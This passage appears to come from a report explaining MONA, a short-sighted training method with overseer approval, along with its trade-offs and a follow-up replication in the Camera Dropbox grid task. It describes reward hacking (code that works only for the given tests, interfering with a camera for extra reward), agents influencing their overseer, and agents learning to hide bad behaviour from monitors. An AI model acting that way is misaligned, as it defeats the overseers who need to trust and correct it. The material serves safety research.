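Between a pure prediction and an actual result there are several intermediate kinds of approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

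1. The overseer asks whether the step would help with their own plan for finishing the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues.
3. The overseer relies on a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator and the overseer uses that result.
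6. The overseer uses the final reward from the real task, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

They expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than producing one. A critic trained on a successor's real results belongs near the end of the list.

### A learned value or an overseer's judgement

A successor's critic can learn from consequences that nobody predicted. If a grip on a knife looks firm but slips during cutting, the critic can learn from the failed cuts to give that grip a low value, while an overseer who sees only the grip would probably approve it. But the critic also learns any errors in the later reward. If that reward counts a bad cut as a good one, the critic gives a high value to states that lead to such cuts.

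An overseer can consider what the task is for and object to a step that looks strange, even without knowing how the step might exploit the reward. But some strange steps are excellent. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Top players thought the move was a mistake and understood how good it was only after the game. A program trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

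Suppose an agent can leave its successor in one of three states (with invented values):

| State | Real value | Critic's estimate | Overseer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and familiar | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Excellent but surprising | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Exploits the reward | 1 | 10 | 3 |

The critic leads the agent to the third state, whose true value is 1, while the overseer leads it to the first, whose true value is 6. Without the third state, the critic would lead the agent to the second, whose true value is 9. If training finds a way to exploit the reward with probability f, following the critic yields 9 − 8f on average, so the overseer is the better guide when f is greater than 3/8.

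Short-sighted training does not necessarily reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Apart from notation, this is the exit-value objective. But in both results, performance means ordinary reward, so approval that matched these values would reproduce any flaw in that reward. To be useful, an overseer therefore has to judge steps by what the designer actually wants.

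### How far approval can replace results

The overseer can also make the opposite mistake by approving a harmful step. If the overseer in the example rated the third state at 7 instead of 3, the agent would choose it. Filan raised this objection with Lindner and credited it to Richard Ngo, who published a critique of short-sighted training in 2020. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and a reader approves of the first paragraph because they expect the finished book to sell well. If they don't notice that the book is turning into propaganda, their approval rewards the start of a harmful plan.

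MONA removes only the agent's incentive to arrange for higher rewards at later steps, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that the agent still has an incentive to influence its overseer. MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote code that worked only for the tests it was given, and the length penalty was partly meant to discourage this. Designers therefore need to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

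Designers can also let the agent look a limited number of steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small grid where the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can collect a second reward by interfering with a camera. Looking further ahead generally improved performance but made this exploit more common. When the approval was less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, one setting worked without the exploit. Erskine and Lehnert let each agent look only one agent ahead in the chain. This limit offers no general protection, because the exploit in the coding task needs only two steps.

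*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up the grid experiment. Using the data released with the original experiment, it confirmed that the exploit appeared in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and 0% with MONA, and that agents trained with MONA did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. This is only a partial replication because it did not repeat the full neural-network training.

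Heath then replaced the perfect approval with simple learned models that predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the exploit. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one training run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to exploit the reward. The learned models also needed examples of the exploit to train on, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer may not recognise one.

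MONA may reduce performance, so Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of 2025. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, and to consider MONA where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They also warned against using a monitor's score as a reward in ordinary training over many steps, because the agent may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding it.
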